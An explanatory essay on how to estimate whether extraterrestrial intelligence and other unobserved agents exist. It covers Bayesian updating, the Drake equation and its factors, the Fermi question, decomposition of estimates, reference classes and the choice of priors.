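# Estimating whether unobserved intelligent agents exist when there is no direct evidence

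## What is being estimated, and the ideas the method needs

Scientists and philosophers have long tried to estimate the probability that unobserved intelligent agents exist. The case they have studied most is extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), meaning beings or machines of non-human origin beyond Earth that are capable of technology. The same question comes up about whoever might be running our universe as a simulation, about civilizations that may have existed on Earth and vanished before humans appeared, and about gods. Nobody has direct evidence in any of these cases.

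Even without direct evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence, some data bear on whether it exists. Astronomers have measured how fast the Milky Way forms stars and how commonly those stars have planets. A radio search that detected nothing also provides data, as long as it could have detected something. People's decisions can imply an estimate even when nobody states one. Gray's *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) recounts that Senator William Proxmire cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1981 on the argument that any such beings would already be in the solar system. He was in effect acting on a probability close to zero. In the interview *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Frank Drake, the astronomer who ran the first such search in 1960, supposed that there were 10,000 detectable civilizations among perhaps 100 billion stars and concluded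 that a realistic search must cover 10 million stars.

Probability here means a credence, which is how strongly someone should believe a claim on the evidence at hand. It cannot be a frequency, because there is only one Milky Way, and it either holds another civilization or does not. Most Bayesians accept the two rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The first is that credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to one. The second is that when evidence arrives, a person should rule out every possibility it excludes and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally.

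### An animal in a wood

Ecologists face a small version of the problem whenever they fail to find an animal. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues work through a case like this in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*. A rare species may or may not live in a particular wood. Past records show it in about one in four similar woods. That figure is the base rate, and the similar woods are the reference class. The prior, which is the probability that the animal is there before anyone visits, is therefore 25 percent. A visit to a wood where the animal lives finds it half the time, and six visits to this wood find nothing.

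Among 1,000 such woods, 250 would have the animal, and six visits in a row would miss it in one out of 64 of those, or about four woods. The other 750 have no animal, so every visit there would be blank. In total, about 754 woods would give six blank visits, and only about four of them would have the animal. Six blank visits therefore lower the probability that the animal is present from 25 percent to a posterior of about 0.5 percent.

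The same sum in symbols, with ψ for the prior, p for the chance of detection on one visit and n for the number of blank visits, is:

posterior = ψ(1 − p)ⁿ / [ψ(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − ψ)]

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use with odds. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true: here 1/64 if the animal is present and 1 if it is absent. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor, and

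posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Prior odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 192.

The probability that the animal is present depends on the prior as well as on the 1/64 chance that six visits would miss a resident animal. If the species lived in three woods out of four, six blank visits would leave a probability of nearly 5 percent, almost ten times as high as with the earlier prior. People often ignore the prior and take the 1/64, or 1.6 percent, as the chance that the animal is there. This mistake is known as the inverse fallacy or base-rate fallacy, and Wintle and colleagues point to published wildlife studies that make it.

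The quality of the search matters just as much. If each visit had only a 5 percent chance of finding a resident animal, six blank visits would lower the 25 percent prior only to about 20 percent. Wintle and colleagues show the effect with surveys of a tree frog at 64 sites in eastern Australia. Searching a stream at night detected a resident frog 56 percent of the time, while a tape recorder left to catch its call detected one 35 percent of the time. At the sites where the frog was most likely to live, an ecologist needed about nine blank searches in a row, or 18 blank recordings, to be 95 percent sure it was absent. Both figures assume that the nights are independent. If a drought keeps the frogs silent all season, ten quiet nights provide little more evidence than one.

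For ETI, the detection side of this calculation is hard but familiar. The main difficulty is the base rate, because we have no records from a large sample of similar galaxies and Earth is the only planet we know to be inhabited. Bayes' rule cannot supply the missing prior, because it only converts one probability into another.

### The Drake equation

Drake's way round the missing base rate was to build one out of parts. The National Academy of Sciences had asked him to convene a workshop on the chances of detecting extraterrestrials, and he needed an agenda. He listed what the experts would have to know, gave each item a session, and noticed that the items multiplied together gave the number he was after. He put the result on a blackboard at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia on 1 November 1961. "Seven topics, seven sessions" is how Drake, in *Reflections on the Equation*, later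 described it:

N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. The table explains the factors and shows the 1961 guesses beside the values Drake gave in the interview fifty years later. Stern and Gerya (2024) list the 1961 guesses in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*. The bottom row gives the product of each column.

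| Factor | Meaning | 1961 guesses | Drake, fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Stars that form in the Milky Way each year | 1 | 10 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.2–0.5 | 0.8 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per system with planets | 1–5 | 3 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets on which life begins | 1 | 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those on which intelligence develops | 1 | 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of civilizations that become detectable | 0.1–0.2 | 1 |
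| L | Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 1,000–100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| N | Product | 20–50,000,000 | 240,000 |

The multiplication works for the same reason that a village with ten births a year and lifespans of eighty years has about 800 inhabitants: a rate of arrival times a length of stay gives the number present. (Drake himself usually quoted 10,000 for N, not 240,000. He let the first six factors cancel to about one, which leaves N equal to L.)

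In 1961 only the star-formation rate rested on good measurements. Both columns also use a probability of 1 for life beginning on a habitable planet and for intelligence following. Drake defended these values by arguing that chemists have found many routes to the molecules of life and that brains have grown over the history of the Earth. Other authors consider these values far too high. Stern and Gerya argue that a technological species needs oceans, dry land and at least half a billion years of plate tectonics, and they put f_i below 0.002 and possibly below 0.00003.

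N is an average, so it can be less than one. An N of 0.01 means that a hundred galaxies like ours would together hold an average of one detectable civilization. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give the chance that a galaxy holds none as very nearly e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718. This is 99 percent when N is 0.01 and 37 percent when N is 1. Authors disagree on whether N includes humanity. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, insist that it does, since every factor applies to Earth as much as to anywhere else.

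Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published values of N, ranging from 3×10⁻⁴, which implies that the galaxy is almost certainly empty, to 10⁸ civilizations. The range is still wide in more recent work, with Stern and Gerya's upper limits for N running from 0.0004 to 20,000, depending on the inputs. Baak and Snoek describe two schools of thought, one that sets most of the fractions near one, so that N is close to R∗ times L, and another that arrives at an N of one or less.

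### Powers of ten

Numbers this far apart are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, takes up the same space. The step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of N is the sum of the logarithms of the seven factors.

Suppose three fractions could each lie anywhere from 0.01 to 1, so their product could lie anywhere from one in a million to 1. Taking the ordinary midpoint of each range, about 0.5, gives a product of about 0.13, which is in the highest of the six orders of magnitude the product could span. Taking the logarithmic midpoint, 0.1, gives 0.001, which is the middle of the product's range on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary midpoints tend to give high estimates, and the effect grows with each added factor.

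The logarithmic scale also shows which factors are most uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty in R∗ at about 0.9 orders of magnitude and that in L at more than eight, so even a perfect measurement of star formation would barely change the spread in N. Drake recognized this from the start, saying that the answer would be only as good as the factor people knew least about. With enough independent factors of comparable uncertainty, the logarithm of their product approximately follows a bell curve, and the product is called lognormal. Seven factors are too few for this when one is far more uncertain than the rest.

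In lectures, Drake would ask everyone in the room to write down a guess at L and then have someone work out the mean. If 90 people out of 100 write 100 years, nine write 2,000 and one writes a billion, the mean is about ten million years. Nobody in the room believes that figure, and it comes almost entirely from the single guess of a billion. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back into years, is about 154 years.

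The right mean depends on what the slips stand for. If they describe a hundred actual civilizations, the ten million is correct, because N depends on the true average lifetime and one civilization that lasts a billion years outweighs the rest. If they are a hundred guesses at a single unknown quantity, the ten million mostly reflects one optimist's guess. Drake moved between the two readings. He called the arithmetic mean "strictly correct" but found it offensive to intuition, so he used a geometric mean, which he put at 10,000 years. But his example in that interview, in which one civilization in a hundred lasts a billion years and the others 70, has a geometric mean of about 83 years.

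### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question eleven years before the Green Bank meeting, at lunch in Los Alamos, New Mexico. For *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones collected letters from the three colleagues who ate with him, and dated the lunch to the summer of 1950 using a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers that one of them remembered. All three recalled Fermi asking where everybody was, and two said everyone at the table knew at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York wrote that Fermi then went through what is, in outline, the Drake equation, estimating the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on such a planet, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology. According to York, Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. Of the discussion that followed Fermi's question, Edward Teller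 remembered only a remark about how far away extraterrestrials might be.

People began calling the question a paradox in the 1970s, after Michael Hart argued that extraterrestrials do not exist because they are not here. Frank Tipler later extended Hart's argument. Gray found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print before 1977, and he objects to both words. He thinks Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrials. He also thinks the absence of visitors is a paradox only if one assumes that travel between stars is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, and that they would settle Earth and stay for millions of years.

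Gray's history is weaker than his logic. He quotes York's letter from the point where Fermi turns to explanations, such as the impossibility of interstellar flight, and leaves out the calculation that came before. Yet the explanations are the part York called hazy and advised Jones to discount. Gray is right that there is no logical contradiction. But as Milan Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), the probabilities still conflict, and changing the name doesn't remove the conflict. He added that advances in astrobiology have made it worse.

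Of the published estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, 64 percent put N above 100. If N is 100, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who accepts such a figure and also thinks we would have noticed some of those civilizations by now is committed to saying that the empty sky we see was extremely unlikely. Either N is smaller, civilizations are harder to notice, or people are more confident in these expectations than is justified. Sandberg and colleagues defend the last explanation.

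### Why extraterrestrials come first

ETI makes the best main case because outsiders can check much of the work. Astronomers have measured some of the factors with telescopes, engineers can calculate the sensitivity of radio searches, and two authors who disagree about N can usually find the factor they disagree on. The inputs also improve. The astrophysicist Ed Turner told Scientific American for *How Many Aliens Are in the Milky Way?* that when Drake wrote his equation, almost any factor might have been the one that makes life rare. Since then, astronomers have found that planets are the norm, and the origin of life has become one of the largest unknowns. Finding life on Mars or an icy moon that arose independently of life on Earth would greatly reduce that uncertainty. It is hard to name an observation that would reduce the uncertainty about simulators or gods as much.

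The analyst first specifies exactly which agents are meant, where and when, then breaks the claim into factors and gives each factor a prior that covers a range of values. The analyst carries those ranges through the calculation, allowing for the fact that observers can only find themselves in places that produced observers. The next step is to update on the searches that found nothing and on the absence of visitors. Finally, the analyst changes the inputs to see how far the answer moves.

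## Stating the claim and breaking it into factors

The question "Is anyone out there?" covers many different claims, so it has no single probability. The analyst first has to specify what counts as an agent, which region of space and time to consider, and whether the agent must be detectable by us.

Telescopes could not detect a highly intelligent animal that built nothing, so most of this literature counts technology rather than intelligence. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, prefers the phrase "technologically capable entities", partly because machines could be more common than the living things that first built them. Counting machines means including those that outlive their makers, which lengthens L.

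Crawford also shows how much the estimate depends on whether it counts species that exist now or all that have ever existed. Suppose one technological species arises in the Milky Way every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, around one star in 100 million, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away. But about ten billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, enough for roughly one star in ten to have hosted one. Radio searches could easily miss all the species alive today, whereas a search for old artefacts in the Solar System would look for traces of any of the ten billion.

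Detectability enters the Drake equation through f_c and through L, which counts only the years when a civilization gives off signals. To estimate whether civilizations exist at all, we drop f_c and use their whole lifetime for L. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) makes such changes easy by combining the first six factors into a single birth rate.

### Has there ever been anyone else?

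Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, ask whether any other technological species has ever existed. This lets them drop L altogether. They also start from the number of stars that exist instead of the number that form each year:

A = N∗ × f_p × n_p × f_bt

A is the expected number of technological species that have ever arisen, N∗ is the number of stars in the region, and f_p is again the fraction of stars with planets. The factor n_p is the average number of planets in the habitable zone of such a star, the range of distances at which a planet's surface could hold liquid water. The factor f_bt is the chance that a given habitable-zone planet ever produces a technological species, which covers the emergence of life, intelligence and technology.

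Frank and Sullivan take 2×10²² stars for the observable universe and 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, which makes 4×10²¹ planets. Nobody knows f_bt, so they calculate how small it would have to be for A to equal 0.01, meaning that a technological species would appear in about one of every 100 runs of the universe's history. The answer is 0.01 divided by 4×10²¹, or 2.5×10⁻²⁴ per planet.

A true chance above this line does not guarantee that other such species have existed, although the paper concludes that it does. On the line, the expected number of other species is 0.01, so the chance that there has been even one is about 1 percent. That chance reaches 63 percent when f_bt is 2.5×10⁻²² and 95 percent at about 7.5×10⁻²². We are almost certainly alone if f_bt is below the line, but for more than two orders of magnitude above it, the answer remains uncertain.

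A threshold as small as one chance in 10²⁴ does not make other species likely, because Sandberg and colleagues treat the chance of life beginning on a habitable planet as uncertain over about 200 orders of magnitude.

The estimate depends on the region as much as the date. Frank and Sullivan estimate that the Milky Way has about 60 billion habitable-zone planets. If one such planet in 10¹⁵ produces a technological species, the expected number over the galaxy's whole history is 0.00006, and we are almost certainly the only one it has ever had. At the same rate, the expected number in the observable universe is four million.

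### The chain rule

Both equations rest on the chain rule of probability, which gives the chance that several things are all true. For a habitable planet, with the bar read as "given":

P(life, intelligence and technology) = P(life) × P(intelligence | life) × P(technology | life and intelligence)

The multiplication rule is exact even when the events are dependent, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier ones. Drake's f_i is therefore the fraction of planets *with life* on which intelligence develops. Those planets are not a random sample of habitable planets, and the conditions that helped life begin on them may also help or hinder later steps.

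In a hypothetical set of 1,000 habitable planets, half orbit calm stars and half orbit stars with violent flares. Life begins on 90 percent of the planets around calm stars and on 10 percent of the others. Where there is life, intelligence follows at the same two rates. An analyst who averages each factor over the two kinds of star gets 0.5 for both, multiplies them, and expects intelligence on 250 planets.

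A direct count gives a different answer. Intelligence develops on 405 of the 450 planets with life around calm stars, and on five of the 50 around flaring stars. The correct f_i is 410 out of 500, or 0.82, because most planets with life orbit calm stars. The error grows when favourable conditions are rare. If both steps are certain around one star in 100 and impossible around the rest, multiplying the averages gives one planet in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 100.

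One remedy is to do the calculation separately for each kind of place and add the results. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) does this by type of star and age of the galaxy, and Baak and Snoek note that the equation can be written as a sum over classes of planet.

A shared cause can also make the true answer lower than the simple product. Life might begin most easily on planets covered by deep ocean, where no species could light a fire or smelt metal. Planets with life would then be less suited to technology than the average planet.

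Ignorance creates the same problem. Suppose all habitable planets are alike, but we do not know whether f_l and f_i are both 0.9 or both 0.1. If these are equally likely, our estimate of each fraction is 0.5, but our estimate of their product is 0.41, as before. Finding life on a second planet would raise our estimate of f_i as well as f_l, because it would make the higher values more likely.

### Missing routes and long chains

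The chain rule gives the probability of one route to an outcome, so a full estimate must also include other routes. The usual Drake factors describe life on a planet that orbits a star, but Kipping and Lewis also mention life on moons of planets that drift between the stars, which tides could keep warm, and the deliberate seeding of life by another species. Expected numbers from separate routes add up, so a side route that contributes 0.01 civilizations barely changes a main estimate of 1,000 but makes up nearly all of the total if the main estimate is 0.0001. Searching for other routes therefore matters most when the main estimate is low.

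Using the *fraction* of planets on which technology develops also omits repeat occurrences, as Crawford points out. A planet like Earth could in principle produce dozens of technological species, one after another, over a billion years or more, but it would be counted only once.

Long lists of factors bring a further danger, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

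Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't condition the later probabilities enough on the earlier stages succeeding, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They also leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near zero or one, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten stages each have a 90 percent chance of success, all ten succeed about 35 percent of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 70 percent will put the total below 3 percent.

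The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable, and relies instead on the gap between 25 and 75 percent after four stages. That gap is a better test, but it still comes from only one election.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he knew of only one plausible route. He agreed that people find it hard to update far enough on imagined successes, but he defended long chains in general. He gave the example of businesses, which predict sales by estimating the share of people who get through each step towards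 a purchase and multiplying the shares. He said this works much better than guessing the final figure.

Kaufman's example shows that a long chain of factors is not a fallacy in itself, and that it can be reliable when each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. A business can get such figures by counting the people who reach each step and the people who go on to the next, but nobody can do this for the later factors in the Drake equation. The risk of error grows when an author adds factors, as supporters of the Rare Earth hypothesis do. They hold that planets like ours are scarce, and Baak and Snoek count five extra fractions in the supporters' version of the equation. If an analyst sets each of these at a cautious-looking 0.1, N falls by a factor of 100,000.

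With so many planets, though, the reluctance to use extreme probabilities can also make N much too high. Setting life, intelligence and technology at 0.1 each gives 60 million technological species over the history of the Milky Way. If the true chance of life beginning is one in 10²⁰, the value of 0.1 for that factor is too high by 19 orders of magnitude. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar effect, in which moderate probabilities for many alternative routes can add up to an inflated total. For example, ten independent routes at 20 percent each would give an 89 percent chance that at least one works.

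### Do people estimate better in parts?

Psychologists have tested whether breaking a quantity into factors improves estimates of it. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating factors and multiplying them. Six of the ten quantities were in the millions or billions. The table shows typical errors for six of the ten. An error of 10 means that estimates were ten times too high or ten times too low.

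| Quantity | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24,100,000 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4,243,000,000 | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
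| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a typical improvement of about fourfold.

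Their explanation is that people have little feel for very large numbers, and that good factors let them avoid guessing one. They attribute the failure on the Argentine immigrants question to parts that were no easier to estimate than the total, and to errors that were not independent. Errors in the same direction compound, so two factors that are each 20 percent too high make the product 44 percent too high. The method also didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy. People who estimated the parts expected 33 percent of their answers to fall within 10 percent of the truth, but only 9 percent did.

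Results from other experiments differ on how much decomposition helps. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a range of values as well as a best guess, and found that decomposition did not significantly improve accuracy or calibration. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, while those who broke the problem into parts tended to guess too high.

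In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into online groups of four. They told half the groups to break each problem into steps and the other half to combine their first guesses. The groups that used steps did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a further experiment with 160 people, those who used steps in a group improved on their first guesses more than those who used steps alone. The people working alone also improved, but the experiment compared them only with their own answers to questions they had not worked through, so some of their gain may have come from thinking for longer.

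All of these experiments dealt with quantities, but *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested probabilities, so it is closer to the chain rule. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and the probabilities they built up from conditional ones were more accurate and more consistent than their direct answers.

MacGregor and Armstrong's results suggest that decomposition helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For ETI, the astronomical factors are easier to estimate, but the biological ones probably aren't, because someone with no idea how often planets produce technological species has little more idea how often they produce life. Frank and Sullivan's single factor f_bt reflects this ignorance better than three separate guesses would.

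### What astronomers have counted

Measurements over the past fifteen years or so suggest that the Milky Way turns roughly two solar masses of gas into stars each year, which is at the bottom of the range of 2 to 16 solar masses that Sandberg and colleagues allowed in 2018. New stars average around half the mass of the Sun, so R∗ is about four stars per year.

Frank and Sullivan cite a survey that looked for planets whose gravity briefly brightens the light of a more distant star. The survey found an average of at least one planet per star, so they set f_p, the fraction of stars with planets, at about 1.

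Rocky planets in habitable zones are harder to count. Frank and Sullivan's figure of 0.2 per star comes from a 2013 analysis of Sun-like stars, although most stars are smaller and dimmer than the Sun. They also cite a 2015 analysis that found only 0.06. In 2021 a team led by Steve Bryson used the final data from NASA's Kepler space telescope to estimate between 0.37 and 0.60 per Sun-like star, with error margins from 0.16 to 1.5. Kepler detected very few small planets in orbits as long as Earth's, so astronomers have to extrapolate from larger planets and shorter orbits. They also define the edges of the habitable zone differently.

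A disagreement this size barely affects the final answer. If Frank and Sullivan had used 0.06 instead of 0.2, their threshold would have risen from 2.5×10⁻²⁴ to about 8×10⁻²⁴.

Astronomers can say how many rocky planets receive about the right amount of starlight, but they have no similar count of how many develop life. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) stresses that there is only one biosphere to generalize from.

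The boundary between the measured and unmeasured factors also causes mistakes. According to Sandberg and colleagues, values for n_e run from below 10⁻¹² to above 1, largely because authors disagree about which requirements belong in n_e and which in f_l. An analyst might take n_e from an astronomer who counts any rocky planet in the right orbit, and f_l from a chemist who assumes an ocean and a stable atmosphere. Neither factor then includes the chance that the planet has an ocean and a stable atmosphere, so N comes out too high. The analyst can prevent this by writing down, for each factor, which conditions the earlier factors already cover.

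### Which cases to compare

Even with a perfect count of planets, the base rate of life would depend on which planets are included. Of the Sun's eight planets, only Earth is known to have life, which gives a rate of 12.5 percent. Counting only the four rocky planets gives 25 percent, and counting only planets with surface oceans gives 100 percent, because Earth is the only one. This dependence is called the reference class problem. Narrower classes contain cases more like the one in question, but fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the case itself.

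The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He concluded that conditional probabilities are more basic than unconditional ones. On that view, "the probability of life on a planet" is incomplete until someone specifies what else is known about the planet. The chain rule requires the analyst to specify this at every step, but it doesn't determine which class is best.

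A popular way to reason from a single example is to assume that it is typical, which is called the Copernican principle. Kipping and Lewis show where this works and where it fails. Someone who had seen only the Solar System might have guessed that planets like Neptune are common elsewhere, and astronomers have since found that they are. Someone who knew only Earth might have guessed that most planets have liquid water on their surfaces, but the rest of the Solar System shows otherwise. Life on Earth does not seem to depend on Neptune, but it does depend on surface water, so we could only have found ourselves on a planet that has it, however rare such planets are.

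Anyone using the principle should therefore ask whether we would still be here if the feature were missing. Life, intelligence and technology all fail this test, so the principle cannot supply f_l, f_i or f_c. Baak and Snoek argue that our existence still provides some evidence about these factors, but that is a separate question. Even a feature that passes the test may not be typical. For example, the Solar System has no planets between Earth and Neptune in size, although they are among the most common that astronomers have found.

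### Has evolution repeated itself?

Another possible base rate is how often intelligence has evolved on Earth. Some features, such as image-forming eyes and powered flight, evolved independently in several groups of animals. Crows, apes, dolphins and octopuses all solve problems well, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple nervous system. If intelligence has appeared several times on one planet, perhaps it is likely on any planet with life.

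These cases are less independent than separate planets would be, because the animals all evolved on Earth and inherited complex cells, many-celled bodies and nerve cells from common ancestors. They are evidence about the chance of intelligence *given* complex animals, while f_i is the chance given any life at all, including on worlds where life never gets beyond microbes. Complex cells of the kind that make up animals and plants seem to have arisen only once on Earth. Problem-solving is also not the same as technology, and as far as anyone knows, only one lineage has built a radio telescope.

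Earth's history is better evidence about how high the rate at which technological species appear could be than about how low. Animals lived on land for about 400 million years before a technological species appeared. If such species arose at random on planets like ours, once every 100 million years on average, the chance that none would appear for 400 million years would be e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. Earth's history therefore counts against very high rates, provided the rate was steady and no earlier civilization vanished without trace. It sets no comparable lower limit, because the people doing the calculation will always belong to a technological species, however rare such species are.

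## Choosing a prior where there is no base rate

Nobody has a base rate for how often habitable planets produce technological species, but Bayes' rule still requires a prior for the chance that one does. This chance, q, which Frank and Sullivan wrote as f_bt, could lie anywhere between zero and one.

The oldest advice is to give all the alternatives the same probability if we know of no reason to favour one of them. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, traces the idea to a paper Leibniz wrote in 1678. The principle works well in simple cases. If someone hides a prize behind one of three doors, a guess has a one in three chance of being right.

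The principle of indifference can give conflicting answers when a quantity varies continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's sides are shorter than six inches is 1/2. Such a cube has faces smaller than 1/4 of a square foot and a volume smaller than 1/8 of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if every area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is. We have no reason to prefer length to area or volume, so the principle supports all three answers.

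The same thing happens with q. If we are sure that it lies between one in a million and 1, we could spread our probability evenly over the fraction itself, over its logarithm, or over the number M in "one planet in M".

| Quantity with an even spread | Chance that q is above 0.1 | Chance that q is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction q | 90% | 0.1% |
| The logarithm of q | 17% | 50% |
| M, where q is one in M | 0.001% | 99.9% |

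Without any data, an analyst who spreads probability evenly over the fraction q is almost sure that q is above 0.001, while one who spreads it evenly over M is almost sure that q is below 0.001.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that two problems in which we know the same things get the same probabilities. This sometimes singles out one prior, but only after someone has decided which ways of restating a problem leave it unchanged. Critics still object that the principle derives information from ignorance. Its defenders reply that any unequal assignment would imply knowledge we don't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics would rather give a range of probabilities, perhaps all the way from 0 to 1, or none at all. Either choice is honest, but someone who starts with the full range can never narrow it, because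 it includes priors too extreme for any evidence to shift.

### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

The uniform prior gives every value of q between 0 and 1 the same density. It is simple, and it leads to a convenient formula for learning from experience. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a uniform prior on q, the probability that a habitable planet produces a technological species. With Earth as the only planet examined, the rule gives the next habitable planet a two in three chance of producing one. Part of the error comes from counting Earth, which we could not have found uninhabited, and part comes from the prior. Before any data come in, the prior puts the chance that q is below one in ten billion at one in ten billion. The Milky Way has tens of billions of habitable-zone planets, so anyone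 who uses this prior is practically certain from the start that the galaxy has produced other technological species. Even after a million planets had been found barren, the rule would give the next one about one chance in a million, which still implies some 10,000 successes among ten billion planets.

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that gives the same prior however we describe the quantity. For a fraction such as q, the density is

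1 / (π√(q(1 − q))).

The rule gives more weight to values that a survey could measure more precisely. A survey of 100 planets would measure q to within about one percentage point if the true value were 1 percent, but only to within about five points if it were 50 percent. The prior density is therefore about five times as high at 1 percent as at 50 percent. The curve is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1.

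The Jeffreys prior still puts far too little weight near 0 to express real ignorance about life. It gives a chance of about six in a million that q is below one in ten billion. The prior also depends on when astronomers plan to stop looking, which is an odd thing for our beliefs about other planets to depend on. The formula above applies when they examine a fixed number of planets. If they planned to keep looking until they found one inhabited planet, the same rule would give a density proportional to 1/(q√(1 − q)), which puts far more weight on tiny values.

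### The log-uniform prior and its lower limit

Scientists often choose a log-uniform prior when a quantity could span many powers of ten. Between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, its density is

1 / (q ln(b/a)).

A log-uniform prior favours no scale, and squaring, cubing or inverting a log-uniform quantity gives another log-uniform quantity. This solves the cube puzzle. If the sides run from a hundredth of a foot to one foot, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 85 percent, and we get the same answer from areas and volumes. However, the answer now depends on the size of the smallest cube. If the sides start at a thousandth of a foot, the chance rises to 90 percent. With no lower limit, the total is infinite, so the formula does not define a probability distribution.

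For ETI, the lower limit largely determines the answer. Suppose a galaxy has 10¹⁰ sites where a technological species could arise, and q is log-uniform between 10⁻ᵏ and 1. The expected number of species is 10¹⁰ × q, which is below one whenever q is below 10⁻¹⁰. The prior covers k powers of ten, and k − 10 of them lie below that point, so

P(expected number below one) = (k − 10) / k.

This is 17 percent if k is 12, 50 percent if k is 20 and 75 percent if k is 40. The chance that the galaxy has no such species is almost the same (49 percent when k is 20), because few values of q are close to the dividing line.

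Nobody has measured the lower limit. An analyst who thinks 10⁻¹² is absurdly small and one who would go down to 10⁻⁴⁰ will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula and astronomical data. The other inputs matter less. With a lower limit of 10⁻²⁰, reducing the upper limit from 1 to 0.001 raises the probability that no agents exist from 50 to 59 percent, and having ten times as many sites lowers it from 50 to 45 percent.

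### Nearly empty or nearly full

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed another U-shaped prior in 1932, with a density proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). Kipping and Lewis explain it with a thought experiment from Jaynes. A chemist adds an unknown compound to a long row of beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in half only if the small differences in temperature and pressure along the bench happened to straddle the point at which it dissolves. Kipping and Lewis replace the beakers with Earth-like planets and the dissolving with the origin of life.

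Planets differ much more than beakers on a bench. Kipping and Lewis answer that there is no reason to expect even very diverse conditions to straddle an unknown threshold. But more varied conditions are more likely to straddle it, so the argument is weaker for planets.

Land covers about 29 percent of Earth's surface, which is an intermediate value. Nobody knows what land fraction to expect on other temperate rocky planets, so *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) adopts the Jeffreys prior, which makes middling values less likely than extreme ones. That prior gives a 41 percent chance of a land fraction between 20 and 80 percent, so Earth is no great surprise. Haldane's prior, with fractions within one millionth of 0 or 1 excluded, gives only a 10 percent chance. Earth is still only weak evidence against Haldane's prior, especially if technological species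 need both land and sea.

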